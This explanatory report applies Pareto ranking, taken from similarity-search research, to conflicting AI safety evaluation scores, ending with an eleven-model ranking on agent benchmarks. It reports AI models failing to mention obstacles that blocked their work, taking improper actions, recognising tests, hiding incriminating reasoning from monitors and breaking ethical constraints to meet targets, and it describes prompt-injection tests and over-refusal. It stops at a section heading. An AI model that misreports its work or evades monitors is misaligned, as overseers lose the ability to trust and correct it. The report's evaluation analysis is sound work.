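# Pareto ranking of conflicting AI safety evaluation scores

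## Safety scores that conflict, and what it means for one model to dominate another

Pareto ranking, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, compares things on several measures without adding the measures up. One thing ranks above another only if it is no worse on any measure and better on at least one. Computer scientists use the method in similarity search, the task of finding the stored items most like a given one, when they have several ways of measuring likeness. AI safety has a similar problem, because developers test each model on many safety evaluations and the results often conflict. Extending the method from similarity search to safety scores is this report's own idea, except where it names a source that does the same.

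A conflict of this kind appeared in November 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for the hardest projects and GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares them with GPT-6 Astra, the flagship from September. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two other tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A firm that mainly fears an AI agent overstepping its authority therefore has a reason to switch to the new models, while a firm that relies on the agent's own account of what it finished has a reason to stay with the old one.

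The other safety results don't resolve the conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews the system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the models. The new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model acts as its developer intends). OpenAI also observed regressions in resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training to refuse, and adjusted both models' refusal boundaries in response.

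### What a safety evaluation measures

A safety evaluation puts a model in situations where it could do harm and grades what it does. The grader may be a fixed rule, a human reader or another AI model, and the score is usually the share of responses that pass or fail. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists such "static evals" alongside monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. Static evaluations are the easiest to rank by because evaluators can give every model the same test.

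A single safety score depends on many design choices. For one jailbreak test in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI used attacker models to write a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had played no part in generating training data, to test whether the model's resistance generalized. The score is the share of attacks that the model refused. Another of OpenAI's jailbreak tests uses attackers that adapt over several turns of conversation, and its scoring rule is much stricter. With a budget of n attempts, the model succeeds only if it withholds unsafe help in all n. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, the model would score 99% with a budget of one attempt and about 37% with a budget of a hundred, and both would be valid measures of jailbreak resistance.

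These scores can be used to compare models tested on the same version of the same test, but none of them measures the rate of harm in ordinary use. OpenAI built its main benchmark of challenging prompts around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it tests the model without the filters and other safeguards used in the product. OpenAI also cautions that figures from its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change.

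Safety scores also depend on the grader. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, Reynolds (2026) had an AI judge grade 54 model outputs while showing it the expected behaviour. The judge's labels never matched Reynolds's on the outputs that Reynolds had labelled as risky. The pilot is tiny, and Reynolds presents it as a check on the method rather than a measurement of any model, but it shows that a judge can have a respectable overall agreement rate and still fail on the few cases that matter most.

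Reynolds also gives a reason for using more than one score. Tests built on harmful requests reward refusal, while tests of exaggerated safety check whether a model refuses harmless requests because their wording resembles dangerous ones. A model that refused everything would get a perfect result on the harmful requests and the worst possible result on the harmless ones. A benchmark that records only "refused" or "answered" can't distinguish a safe model from an over-cautious or confused one.

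### Pointing every score the same way

Before anyone can compare models on several safety scores, higher has to mean safer on all of them or less safe on all of them, and published scores often differ in this. OpenAI reports a defender success rate for prompt injection, an attack in which instructions planted in a web page, an email or other material are meant to redirect the model that reads it. Higher is safer on this measure, and the rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) compares counts of flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, the company's coding agent. Lower is safer here, and GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags as the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

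From here on, lower scores are safer. Subtracting a defender success rate from 100 gives an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model carries out the attacker's instruction. OpenAI's 96.23% becomes 3.77%, and 99.79% becomes 0.21%. A score with no fixed maximum can be negated instead. After the conversion, a gain of three and a half percentage points appears as an eighteenfold drop in successful attacks. Pareto ranking is unaffected because it uses only which model did better, and that stays the same.

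Some scores can't be ranked until someone decides whether higher or lower is safer. A refusal rate, for example, has to be split into the share of harmful requests that the model carries out and the share of harmless requests that it refuses, both of which should be low. Evaluation awareness is harder to classify. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested. This is not itself a harm, but a model that recognizes tests may behave better in them than elsewhere, which makes its other scores less trustworthy. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, and so interprets GPT-6.2's similar scores as a regression. Before ranking models, someone has to decide whether to treat awareness as one more score or as a reason to discount all the others.

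### Four invented models

The four models below and their results on two evaluations are invented to illustrate the definitions. The first evaluation measures how often a model carries out harmful requests from its user, and the second measures how often an outside attacker hijacks the model.

| Model | Harmful requests carried out | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 2% | 30% |
| Birch | 10% | 12% |
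| Cedar | 15% | 20% |
| Dogwood | 20% | 35% |

Each row is a score vector, the list of one model's results on all the evaluations considered. Every evaluation is scored so that lower is safer. Birch's score vector is (10, 12).

Model A dominates model B if A is no worse on any evaluation and better on at least one. Suppose lower scores are better, and A and B have score vectors (a₁, …, aₘ) and (b₁, …, bₘ) on the same m evaluations. A dominates B when aᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every i and aᵢ < bᵢ for at least one i.

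Birch dominates Cedar because it carries out fewer harmful requests (10% against 15%) and attackers hijack it less often (12% against 20%). Anyone who cares about misuse by users, hijacking, or both will rank Birch above Cedar, however they weigh the two risks.

Alder and Birch are a different matter. Alder is much the better at refusing harmful requests, at 2% against 10%, and much the easier to hijack, at 30% against 12%. Two models are incomparable when each is better than the other on some evaluation. The word does not mean that Alder and Birch are equally safe, or that nobody could have good grounds for preferring one. It means that the scores don't settle the matter without some further view about which failure is worse. (Two models with identical score vectors are simply tied.)

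The usual way to supply that further view is a weighted score, which multiplies each result by a weight and adds the products. The next table applies three sets of weights to the same four models. A lower score still means a safer model.

| Model | Equal weights | 80% on harmful requests | 80% on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 16.0 | 7.6 | 24.4 |
| Birch | 11.0 | 10.4 | 11.6 |
| Cedar | 17.5 | 16.0 | 19.0 |
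| Dogwood | 27.5 | 23.0 | 32.0 |

Birch beats Cedar in every column, so its weighted total is better under any positive weights. The difference between the weighted totals of models A and B is the sum of the terms wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), where wᵢ is the weight on evaluation i and aᵢ and bᵢ are the models' scores. If A dominates B, each term is zero or negative and at least one is negative, so A's total is lower. Dominance therefore identifies the pairs of models whose order is the same under all positive weights.

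Birch has a higher weighted score than Alder until harmful requests carry about 69% of the total weight, after which Alder scores higher. In every incomparable pair, either model can come out ahead, depending on which positive weights are used. A weighted score can therefore rank Alder and Birch, but whoever chooses the weights determines the order (objections to this come later).

### Sorting models into fronts

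A model is non-dominated if no other model in the comparison dominates it. The Pareto front is the set of all non-dominated models. In the invented example, the front consists of Alder and Birch. Cedar is excluded because Birch dominates it, and Dogwood is excluded because the other three models all dominate it.

Removing the first front and comparing the remaining models again gives the second front, which is Cedar alone. Removing Cedar leaves Dogwood as the third. Any finite group of models contains at least one that no other member dominates, so each round removes at least one model, and the procedure always ends with every model on exactly one front.

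Each model on the second front is dominated by at least one model on the first, and someone with access to that better model has no safety reason, on these scores, to choose the dominated one. But not every model on the first front is safer than every model on the second. Alder is on the first front and Cedar on the second, yet the two are incomparable, since attackers hijack Cedar less often (20% against 30%). Cedar is on the second front only because Birch dominates it. If Birch's developer withdrew Birch from the market, Cedar would move up to the first front.

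Dominance is transitive, so because Birch dominates Cedar and Cedar dominates Dogwood, Birch must also dominate Dogwood. Incomparability isn't transitive, and we can't infer how Birch and Cedar compare from the fact that Alder is incomparable with both. Knowing which models are on the front therefore doesn't replace comparing the individual pairs. Four models form six pairs, and the eleven models in the later worked ranking form 55.

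### The OpenAI models again

By these definitions, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra are incomparable, because the newer model did better in the simulated workplace tasks and worse at mentioning obstacles. The size of these differences doesn't matter, and neither do the many evaluations on which the two models performed alike. In *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, Owen (2026) relays a headline from the technology site The New Stack that Astra was "twice as likely to hide coding failures", and points out that the headline doesn't name the model Astra was compared with. That omission would be a serious problem for a weighted score, which requires the actual rates, but Pareto ranking requires only the direction of each difference.

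This is convenient when figures are scarce, but it also means the two models would still be incomparable if omissions had risen tenfold and improper actions had fallen only slightly. A person would rarely hesitate to choose between them in that case.

The earlier step, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, shows how much the result depends on which scores are compared. In its own Pareto comparison, OpenAI plotted how safely each model handled harmful requests against how helpful it was on legitimate ones, and reported that GPT-6 Astra was a "Pareto improvement" on the GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 models. The newer model therefore dominates on those two scores. It also did better on the count of flags in the Codex simulation.

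But OpenAI also reports a decline in monitorability, which is how easily an overseer can spot misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. GPT-6 Astra was better able to control that reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it. If monitorability is added as a score, GPT-6 Astra no longer dominates GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two become incomparable. OpenAI still describes GPT-6 Astra as the better aligned of the two, and notes that the worrying findings come largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade its monitors. That is a reasonable argument for giving monitorability less weight, but a firm whose main protection is reading the model's reasoning could reject it.

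Very small differences can also make two models incomparable. In its tests with images, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra generally improved on GPT-5.6 Sol but did slightly worse on hateful content, though the difference was not statistically significant. Under a strict definition of dominance, that difference would still count as a loss, so neither model would dominate the other. The usual remedy is to set a tolerance and treat scores that differ by no more than that amount as equal. How large the tolerance should be depends on how noisy the evaluations are.

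A weighted score always produces a winner or a tie, whereas Pareto ranking may leave a list of models with none ranked above another. This raises the questions of what anyone gains by keeping the scores separate, and how a decision-maker who has ruled out Cedar and Dogwood should choose between Alder and Birch when only one model can be deployed.

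## How similarity search ranks by several distances without merging them

Experts can often compare two things on each property but can't say how to combine those comparisons. In *Supporting Case-Based Retrieval by Similarity Skylines*, Hüllermeier, Vladimirskiy and colleagues describe archaeologists with this problem. They had a database of 126 early medieval graves at Wenigumstadt in southern Germany, containing 1,074 objects, and wanted to pick an interesting grave and find others like it. They could usually compare two graves easily on a single property, such as the material of an object or its position in the grave, but were unwilling or unable to write a formula for the overall similarity of two graves.

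An ordinary nearest-neighbour search sorts items by one overall distance from the query, the item the user wants matches for, so it needs a formula to combine the separate distances. Hüllermeier and colleagues do not use such a formula.

### The similarity skyline

One grave dominates another here if it is no farther from the query on any property and closer on at least one. The similarity skyline is the set of graves that no other grave dominates. ("Skyline" is the database researchers' word for a Pareto front.)

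The archaeologist loses very little by putting off the choice of formula. A grave that dominates another is closer to the query under any overall distance that increases with each separate distance, just as a dominating model ranks higher under any positive weights. The skyline therefore contains the best match under any such formula the archaeologist later chooses.

Hüllermeier and colleagues illustrate the ordinary skyline with ten used cars and a buyer who wants a low price and low mileage. This can also be seen as a similarity search. The query is an ideal car with zero price and zero mileage, and each car's price and mileage are its two distances from that ideal.

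| Car | Price ($1,000) | Mileage (1,000 km) | Front |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 32 | 13 | 1 |
| Land Rover | 26 | 16 | 1 |
| Toyota | 21 | 18 | 1 |
| Volkswagen | 13 | 28 | 1 |
| Honda | 12 | 33 | 1 |
| Nissan | 5 | 113 | 1 |
| Ford | 14 | 29 | 2 |
| Mercedes | 13 | 91 | 2 |
| Acura | 17 | 68 | 3 |
| Cadillac | 24 | 37 | 3 |

Six of the ten cars are on the first front, even with only two properties. The first front, or skyline, can become undesirably large as the number of properties grows, so Hüllermeier and colleagues suggest showing the user a small subset whose members differ as much as possible. The user can then pick the most promising member and ask for others like it. This method shows the user the available trade-offs but doesn't recommend any of them.

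### Peeling off one front after another

Hüllermeier and colleagues stop at the first front, but the last column of the table continues the peeling as in the previous section. After the six cars on the first front are removed, the Ford and the Mercedes form the second. The Acura and the Cadillac come last because the Ford is cheaper and has lower mileage than either.

*Anomaly detection and classification for streaming data using PDEs* (2016) gives the usual names, "nondominated sorting" for the procedure and "Pareto depth" or "Pareto rank" for the number of an item's front. Engineers have long used the procedure in evolutionary algorithms, which improve a set of designs by varying them and keeping the best. *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (2009) recounts that Srinivas and Deb used the first few fronts to decide which designs to preserve. A later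 version of their algorithm, NSGA-II, uses the front number as a design's fitness score.

The front number can also be defined without peeling, as the length of the longest chain of dominance that ends at the item. The Volkswagen dominates the Ford, and the Ford dominates the Acura, which makes a chain of three. The Acura is on the third front because no chain ending at it is longer. Among the invented AI models of the previous section, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood also form a chain of three.

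Hsiao, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-criteria Similarity-based Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis*, treat this number as a measurement and use it to find unusual items, such as an odd path taken by a moving object in a video. Two paths can differ in speed, shape or both, and nobody knows in advance which difference will matter. They compare pairs of paths on each measure and sort the pairs into fronts. An ordinary path resembles many previous ones in some respect, so most of its pairs lie on early fronts, while most pairs of an unusual path lie on later ones. With a weighted sum, they might have had to rerun the detector for every plausible set of weights.

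Depth is a useful measure here because there are many pairs and many fronts. A comparison of a dozen AI models may produce only two or three fronts, so a model's front number would show little more than whether another model dominates it.

### Why the middle of a front mattered

So far each distance has measured a different property. *On Metric Skyline Processing by PM-tree* (Skopal and Lokoč, 2009) describes searches where a single example can't express what the searcher wants. The searcher instead supplies several examples, and each item gets one distance per example.

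*Pareto-depth for Multiple-query Image Retrieval* (Hsiao, Calder and Hero, 2014) uses this arrangement to find pictures that combine the meanings of two query images. In its main illustration, one query shows a forest and the other a mountain. Averaging the two similarities tends to return pictures that closely match one query and have little to do with the other. The Pareto front includes those pictures, but also pictures that partly match both queries.

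With two queries, the pictures on a front can be ordered so that the distance to the forest rises as the distance to the mountain falls. The pictures at either end are very close to one query and may share nothing with the other. In the illustration, the first front holds fifteen pictures, and the tenth, eleventh and twelfth contain both forest and mountain. The algorithm therefore starts in the middle of the first front and works outward to the ends, then does the same with the second front, until it has enough pictures.

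Hsiao and colleagues tested this on two collections, Mediamill, with 29,800 video frames labelled using 101 concepts, and LAMDA, with 2,000 photographs labelled using five. They drew 10,000 random pairs of queries from the first and 1,000 from the second. If a picture shared with each query a label that the other query lacked, it scored the fraction of the two queries' labels that it covered. All other pictures scored zero. This demanding measure suits the purpose because a picture that matches only what the two queries have in common would be easy to find with either query alone.

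The Pareto method beat all four other methods on Mediamill by a small absolute margin. The plotted averages for every method lie between roughly 0.06 and 0.07, on a scale that runs to 1. Statistical tests in a later version of the paper show a more mixed result on LAMDA. The Pareto method's advantage over two of the other methods was not significant when the search returned only two pictures. Its advantage over a third method, a trained classifier, stopped being significant at sixteen pictures or more.

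Hsiao and colleagues also plotted how relevant the pictures were at each position along the first five fronts. Pictures in the middle of the first front were the most relevant. But those in the middles of the second to fifth fronts were more relevant than those at the ends of the first, so returning the whole first front before starting on the second is not the best order. They tried moving to the next front sooner and got larger gains, but it was hard to choose when to move without already knowing which pictures were relevant.

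This is consistent with the definition of dominance, because the pictures at the ends of the first front are usually incomparable with those in the middle of the second, as Alder was with Cedar.

The preference for the middle of the front comes from the task, not from dominance. The user asked for a forest and a mountain, so a perfect forest with no mountain is a failure. A user happy with either would have no reason to avoid the ends. The middle is also harder to define with more than two queries, because the front is no longer a line. In the later version, Hsiao, Calder and Hero suggest using a multidimensional median, or sorting the pictures by how close they are to being equally distant from all the queries, but they tested only pairs of queries. Sorting this way also requires the distances to be in comparable units, which dominance does not. For safety scores, somebody would have to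 decide whether a 5% attack success rate is as bad as carrying out 5% of harmful requests.

### ParetoFuse, step by step

*Searching the Pareto Front* (Oh, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2026) describes ParetoFuse, a system that takes a galaxy and looks for similar ones. Telescopes cover different parts of the sky at different wavelengths, so astronomers have several kinds of data about galaxies, and two galaxies can be alike in one kind and unlike in another. ParetoFuse keeps a separate distance for each kind. A common alternative is to train a foundation model, in this case one neural network that learns from all the kinds together, and measure a single distance between its representations.

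The search starts with a separate encoder for each kind of data. An encoder is a network that compresses its input into a shorter list of numbers, called an embedding. Oh and colleagues train each encoder together with a decoder meant to rebuild the original from the embedding, then discard the decoder. Each encoder is trained only on its own kind of data, so a new instrument needs a new encoder, but the others don't need retraining.

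| Kind of data | Numbers per galaxy | Numbers in the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness in narrow wavelength bands (SPHEREx) | 102 | 64 |
| Brightness in broad wavelength bands (LSST) | 6 | 4 |
| History of star formation | 117 | 64 |
| Spectrum of emitted light | 921 | 256 |

Next, ParetoFuse reduces each galaxy's embedding to a single number. Oh and colleagues try two methods. One is a small neural network, trained to give galaxies with distant embeddings widely different numbers. The other is principal component analysis, a standard technique that keeps the direction in which the data vary most. Both methods lose information, so two galaxies whose spectra differ in many ways can still get nearly the same number.

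The distance for each kind of data is the gap between two points on its line. If zₘ(x) is the number that galaxy x gets for kind m, and q is the query, then

dₘ(q, x) = |zₘ(q) − zₘ(x)|.

Each candidate now has four distances from the query, and ParetoFuse never adds them up at this stage.

To save work, the system compares only a pool of candidates, made up of the 50 galaxies nearest to the query on each of the four kinds of data. The pool holds at most 200 galaxies, and fewer if the lists overlap. This shortcut can't put a galaxy on the front by mistake. If a galaxy is among the nearest 50 on some kind of data, any galaxy that dominates it is at least as near on that kind, and so is also in the pool (ties at the cut-off aside). But the shortcut can miss good candidates. A galaxy that ranks sixtieth on all four kinds is left out, although it may be the best all-round match. In the image search,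 such candidates mattered most.

ParetoFuse then applies the dominance test. Galaxy x dominates galaxy y for query q when

dₘ(q, x) ≤ dₘ(q, y) for every kind m, and dₘ(q, x) < dₘ(q, y) for at least one.

This is the definition used for safety scores, with distances in place of scores. The candidates that survive form the Pareto front, and its size varies from query to query. (The formulas also allow for galaxies that lack some kinds of data, a complication that safety scores share.)

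### Pareto Gold and the return of a single score

The Pareto front varies in size and is unranked, which is awkward for an astronomer who wants the ten best matches. Oh and colleagues therefore add a refinement called Pareto Gold. It joins each galaxy's four embeddings end to end into one list of 388 numbers, measures the straight-line distance between the query's list and each candidate's, and returns the nearest candidates on the front.

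The last step therefore uses a single score, the joined distance, to order the galaxies that passed the dominance test. The square of this distance is the sum of the squared distances in the four separate embeddings, so closeness on one kind of data can make up for distance on another. The formula has no explicit weights, but it still favours some kinds of data. The spectrum supplies 256 of the 388 numbers and the broad-band brightness only four, and an encoder that happens to produce larger numbers will count for more.

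*Exploring Semantic Table Search in Data Lakes* (Christensen, Lissandrini and Hose, 2026) describes a similar compromise. Its system, Thetis++, searches large collections of tables and scores each one separately for matching keywords and for related meaning. It sorts the tables into successive Pareto fronts, treating scores that differ by less than 0.1 as equal. Within each front, it ranks the tables by TOPSIS, a formula that divides a table's distance from the worst possible result by the sum of its distances from the worst and the best. A table with a perfect keyword score and a meaning score of zero gets 0.5, while a table with 0.6 on both gets 0.6, so the balanced table ranks higher.

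Christensen and colleagues chose dominance so that a high score from one kind of search could not make up for a low score from the other, but dominance alone doesn't guarantee this. Near-ties aside, the table with the best keyword score in the collection is on the first front even if its meaning is irrelevant to the query. TOPSIS can move it down within that front but not out of it. The combined rankings were only slightly better than keyword search or semantic search alone, and sorting by TOPSIS without fronts did about as well.

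### What the galaxy experiment found

Oh and colleagues tested ParetoFuse on 5,000 simulated galaxies, using 1,000 others as queries, and had all four kinds of data for every galaxy. They compared it with MOSAIC-lite, a small foundation model trained on the same 20,000 galaxies as the encoders. There is no agreed correct answer for which galaxies are most alike, so they used several indirect measures. Raw-data spread is how far the retrieved galaxies are from the query in the original measurements, relative to the average galaxy. It covers the four kinds of data plus two properties not given to the encoders, redshift and stellar mass. Embedding proximity is the same kind of ratio, calculated in the space the method searches.

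| Measure (lower is closer) | Pareto Gold | Foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw-data spread, nearest galaxy | 0.128 | 0.139 |
| Raw-data spread, five nearest | 0.249 | 0.213 |
| Embedding proximity | 0.249 | 0.153 |

Pareto Gold's first neighbour was 8% closer in the raw data than the foundation model's. With five neighbours, the foundation model was ahead on average by a wider margin. It was also well ahead on embedding proximity, as Oh and colleagues expected, because it searches directly in the embedding space.

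The 8% difference between the two averages comes entirely from one property, the history of star formation, where Pareto Gold cut the spread from 0.285 to 0.169. The published figures imply that the foundation model's neighbour was closer on average over the other five properties, at about 0.110 against 0.120. With five neighbours the pattern reverses, and Pareto Gold lost on the overall average despite being closer on three of the four main kinds of data. If the six properties are kept apart, as ParetoFuse recommends for galaxies, the two methods are incomparable with one neighbour or five.

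It is also unclear how much of the gain at the first neighbour comes from Pareto ranking. A simpler method would skip the front and return the galaxy nearest in the joined embeddings. If the dominance test used the full distance in each embedding, that galaxy would always be on the front, because any galaxy that dominated it would have a smaller joined distance. Pareto Gold and the simpler method would then always return the same first neighbour, so they can disagree here only because the test uses one-number projections, which lose information. The two score almost the same on embedding proximity, at 0.249 and 0.247. Oh and colleagues compare raw-data spread only between Pareto Gold and the foundation model, so the improvement may come mostly from the separate encoders rather than the front.

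They see the main benefit in showing which kinds of data support a match. To measure this, they calculate the fraction of the first ten results that are non-dominated among themselves. Pareto Gold scored highest, at 0.480, against 0.382 for the foundation model. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Pareto Gold takes all its results from the front. By the stated definition, it should score 1 whenever the front has at least ten members, so 0.480 is hard to explain unless many fronts were much smaller. But the case for showing the distances separately doesn't really depend on this measure. An astronomer who can see four distances can tell that two galaxies match in their spectra but not in their history, which a single distance would hide.

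Oh and colleagues list three limitations:

- They tested against only one foundation model, and the results may depend on the encoders and on the projection to one number. Principal component analysis kept little of the variation in the history of star formation, which could make the dominance test unreliable for that kind of data.
- The dominance test becomes more expensive as the number of galaxies and kinds of data grows, and they have not tried it at a larger scale.
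- Their measures partly reflect what each method was built to optimize, and may not capture what an astronomer would consider a relevant match.

### What changes with safety scores

None of these researchers ranks AI models by safety, so applying their methods to safety scores extends their work. Ranking models by safety scores takes fewer steps. A safety evaluation already produces a single number, so there is nothing to encode or project and no information is lost at that step, though the evaluation itself has already reduced thousands of responses to a percentage. A pool is also unnecessary, because a computer can compare a few dozen models pair by pair in an instant.

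Choosing the query takes more thought for safety scores than in similarity search, where it is a real object such as a grave, picture or galaxy. The query can be an ideal model that scores zero on every evaluation, just as an ideal used car would have zero price and zero mileage. A model's distance from the ideal on each evaluation is then its score, so the similarity skyline is the same as the Pareto front of the score vectors.

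A developer could instead use an approved model as the reference profile, the score vector against which others are measured. The distance formula from ParetoFuse could then rate a safer model and a more dangerous one as equally good matches. If the approved model has an attack success rate of 5%, new models at 1% and 9% are both four points away from it. The formula suits galaxies, which can be too bright or too dim to match, but a lower attack success rate is always better, so a comparison with an approved model has to record the direction of each difference as well as its size.

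## A worked ranking of eleven models on four safety benchmarks

ParetoFuse, the galaxy search by Oh and colleagues, can be applied to safety scores by replacing each galaxy with an AI model, each kind of data with a safety evaluation, and the query with a reference profile. If the reference is an ideal model that scores zero on everything, each model's distances from it equal its scores, so the dominance order stays the same.

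The ranking doesn't depend on zero being achievable, because any reference that is at least as safe as every candidate on every evaluation gives the same order. If a model scores aᵢ on evaluation i and the reference scores rᵢ, the distance is aᵢ − rᵢ, and subtracting the same rᵢ from every model's score doesn't change which score is lower. For the four invented models, a reference could combine Alder's 2% on harmful requests with Birch's 12% attack success rate. Birch would be 8 and 0 points from this reference and Cedar would be 13 and 8, so Birch would still dominate Cedar.

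### What the four benchmarks test

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve models on four benchmarks to see whether the benchmarks rank them in the same order. All four test AI agents, models that can act through tools such as email, a file system or a command line.

AgentHarm tests whether an agent will do harm when its own user asks for it. It has 110 basic tasks in eleven categories, including fraud, cybercrime and disinformation, and each requires two to eight tools. An AI judge grades the outcome against human-written criteria for each task. *AgentHarm* (2024) describes the benchmark as a measure of both the propensity and the ability to complete harmful tasks, so a low score can mean that the agent refused or that it tried and failed.

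AgentDojo tests whether an outsider can hijack an agent that is working for an honest user. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the original version, which has 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. In examples from Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, an adaptation for a public library of ready-to-run evaluations, a user might ask who else is coming to a networking event, while an attacker wants the agent to delete a file from the user's cloud drive. The attacker's instruction is placed where untrusted text would normally appear, such as in the body of an email. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that a fixed program, rather than an AI judge, then inspects the simulated environment to see whether the attack worked. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the same criterion and counts an agent as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task.

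InjecAgent also tests hijacking. In its 1,054 cases, the attacker tries to make the agent cause direct harm or steal data, and the agent fails if it calls the attacker's tool. Li and colleagues used the benchmark's enhanced attack prompts because the ordinary ones almost never worked on most of the models.

ODCV-Bench, which Li and Fung helped to create, gives an agent a performance target in one of 40 professional scenarios and tests whether the agent breaks ethical or legal constraints to meet it. The scenarios have no attacker or malicious user. In one version of each scenario, the instructions explicitly order the agent to achieve the outcome, and in the other the agent is only under pressure to do well. A panel of AI judges rates how serious any violation is, and a run counts as misaligned if the median rating is 3 or more.

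Each model attempted 50 AgentHarm tasks, 50 InjecAgent cases and 50 cases from each of five AgentDojo suites, although only five models completed the fifth suite. Li and colleagues took the ODCV-Bench scores from results released with that benchmark, based on 78 to 80 runs per model.

### The published scores

The models include OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. The table gives Li and colleagues' scores as percentages, and lower is safer in every column. It leaves out the twelfth model, Llama 4 Maverick, which has no AgentHarm score. Li and colleagues don't sort the models into fronts, so the last column is a new calculation from their published figures.

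| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench | Front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 24 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4 | 50 | 0 | 36 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6 | 55 | 0 | 33 | 1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 12 | 97 | 0 | 25 | 1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 40 | 2 | 67 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 100 | 0 | 45 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 50 | 0 | 39 | 2 |
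| Minimax M2.7 | 12 | 89 | 0 | 35 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 16 | 76 | 0 | 36 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20 | 97 | 0 | 30 | 2 |

The AgentDojo column may be reversed, so that 100 should be 0 and 40 should be 60. The ranking first uses the table as published, and the evidence for a reversal follows it.

On these figures, which model looks safest depends on the benchmark. GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.5 Plus share the best AgentHarm score, Grok has the best AgentDojo score, and Claude Opus 4.6 has the best ODCV-Bench score. InjecAgent hardly separates the models, since ten failed no cases and Grok failed only one in 50.

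Li and colleagues measure the overall agreement with Kendall's W, a statistic that runs from 0 to 1. To calculate it, rank the eleven models from 1 to 11 on each benchmark, then add up each model's four ranks. If all four benchmarks agreed completely, the safest model would have a total of 4 and the least safe a total of 44. If the rankings had nothing to do with one another, high and low ranks would tend to cancel out, and most totals would lie near the average of 24. W compares the actual spread of the totals with the widest possible spread:

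W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where m is the number of benchmarks, n is the number of models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their average.

Li and colleagues report a W of 0.10 with a p-value of 0.94, meaning that unrelated rankings would show at least that much agreement about 94% of the time. The rounded scores in the table give a W of about 0.15, or 0.19 with the standard correction for ties, and both are still well within the range of chance. This gives no evidence that the benchmarks agree. It also can't show that the benchmarks measure unrelated things, because there are only eleven models and one benchmark barely separates them.

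### The two fronts

In nine of the 55 pairs, one model dominates the other, and in the remaining 46 the two models are incomparable. The nine cases are enough to put five models on the second front:

| Second-front model | Dominated by |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.5 Plus, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-OSS-20B |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen 3.5 Plus |
| Minimax M2.7 | GPT-OSS-20B |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | Qwen 3.5 Plus, GPT-OSS-20B |
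| Kimi K2.5 | GLM-5.1 |

GPT-OSS-20B dominates Minimax M2.7 because it has lower, and therefore better, scores on three benchmarks and ties on the fourth. It scores 6 on AgentHarm against Minimax's 12, 55 on AgentDojo against 89, and 33 on ODCV-Bench against 35. Both score zero on InjecAgent. Once the six first-front models are removed, none of the other five dominates another, so all five form the second front and there is no third.

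Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 each have the lowest score on one benchmark, with no ties, which guarantees them a place on the first front because no other model can match them on that benchmark. GPT-OSS-20B is also on the first front, although it isn't the best on any benchmark where the models' scores differ, because no other model equals or beats it on all four. The three models with lower AgentDojo scores all have higher ODCV-Bench scores.

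GPT-5.4 beats GLM-5.1 by eight points on AgentHarm and one on ODCV-Bench, and the two tie on InjecAgent. GLM-5.1 is on the Pareto front only because its AgentDojo score is 97 rather than 100.

Grok is on the first front even though it has the worst score of the eleven models on three of the four benchmarks, including 74 on AgentHarm, where the next-worst model scores 20. Its AgentDojo score of 40 is enough to put it there, however badly it does on the others. GPT-OSS-120B is on the second front, but it is far safer than Grok on AgentHarm (10 against 74) and ODCV-Bench (39 against 67), and only ten points worse on AgentDojo. Few buyers would choose Grok over it for safety. The two models are incomparable, as Alder and Cedar were, so Grok's earlier front is no reason to prefer it.

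Kimi K2.5's place on the second front depends on rounding. GLM-5.1 is the only model that dominates it, and the two have the same AgentDojo score in the published table. The published confidence intervals imply that Kimi's unrounded score was very slightly lower. If so, the two models are incomparable and Kimi belongs on the first front.

InjecAgent does not change any of the 55 comparisons, so the ranking effectively depends on the other three benchmarks. Ten models tie on InjecAgent, and the eleventh, Grok, is already incomparable with each of them because of its other scores.

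Newer models have replaced several of the eleven, including GPT-5.4, so the fronts illustrate the method but do not show which model is safest today.

### Is the AgentDojo column reversed?

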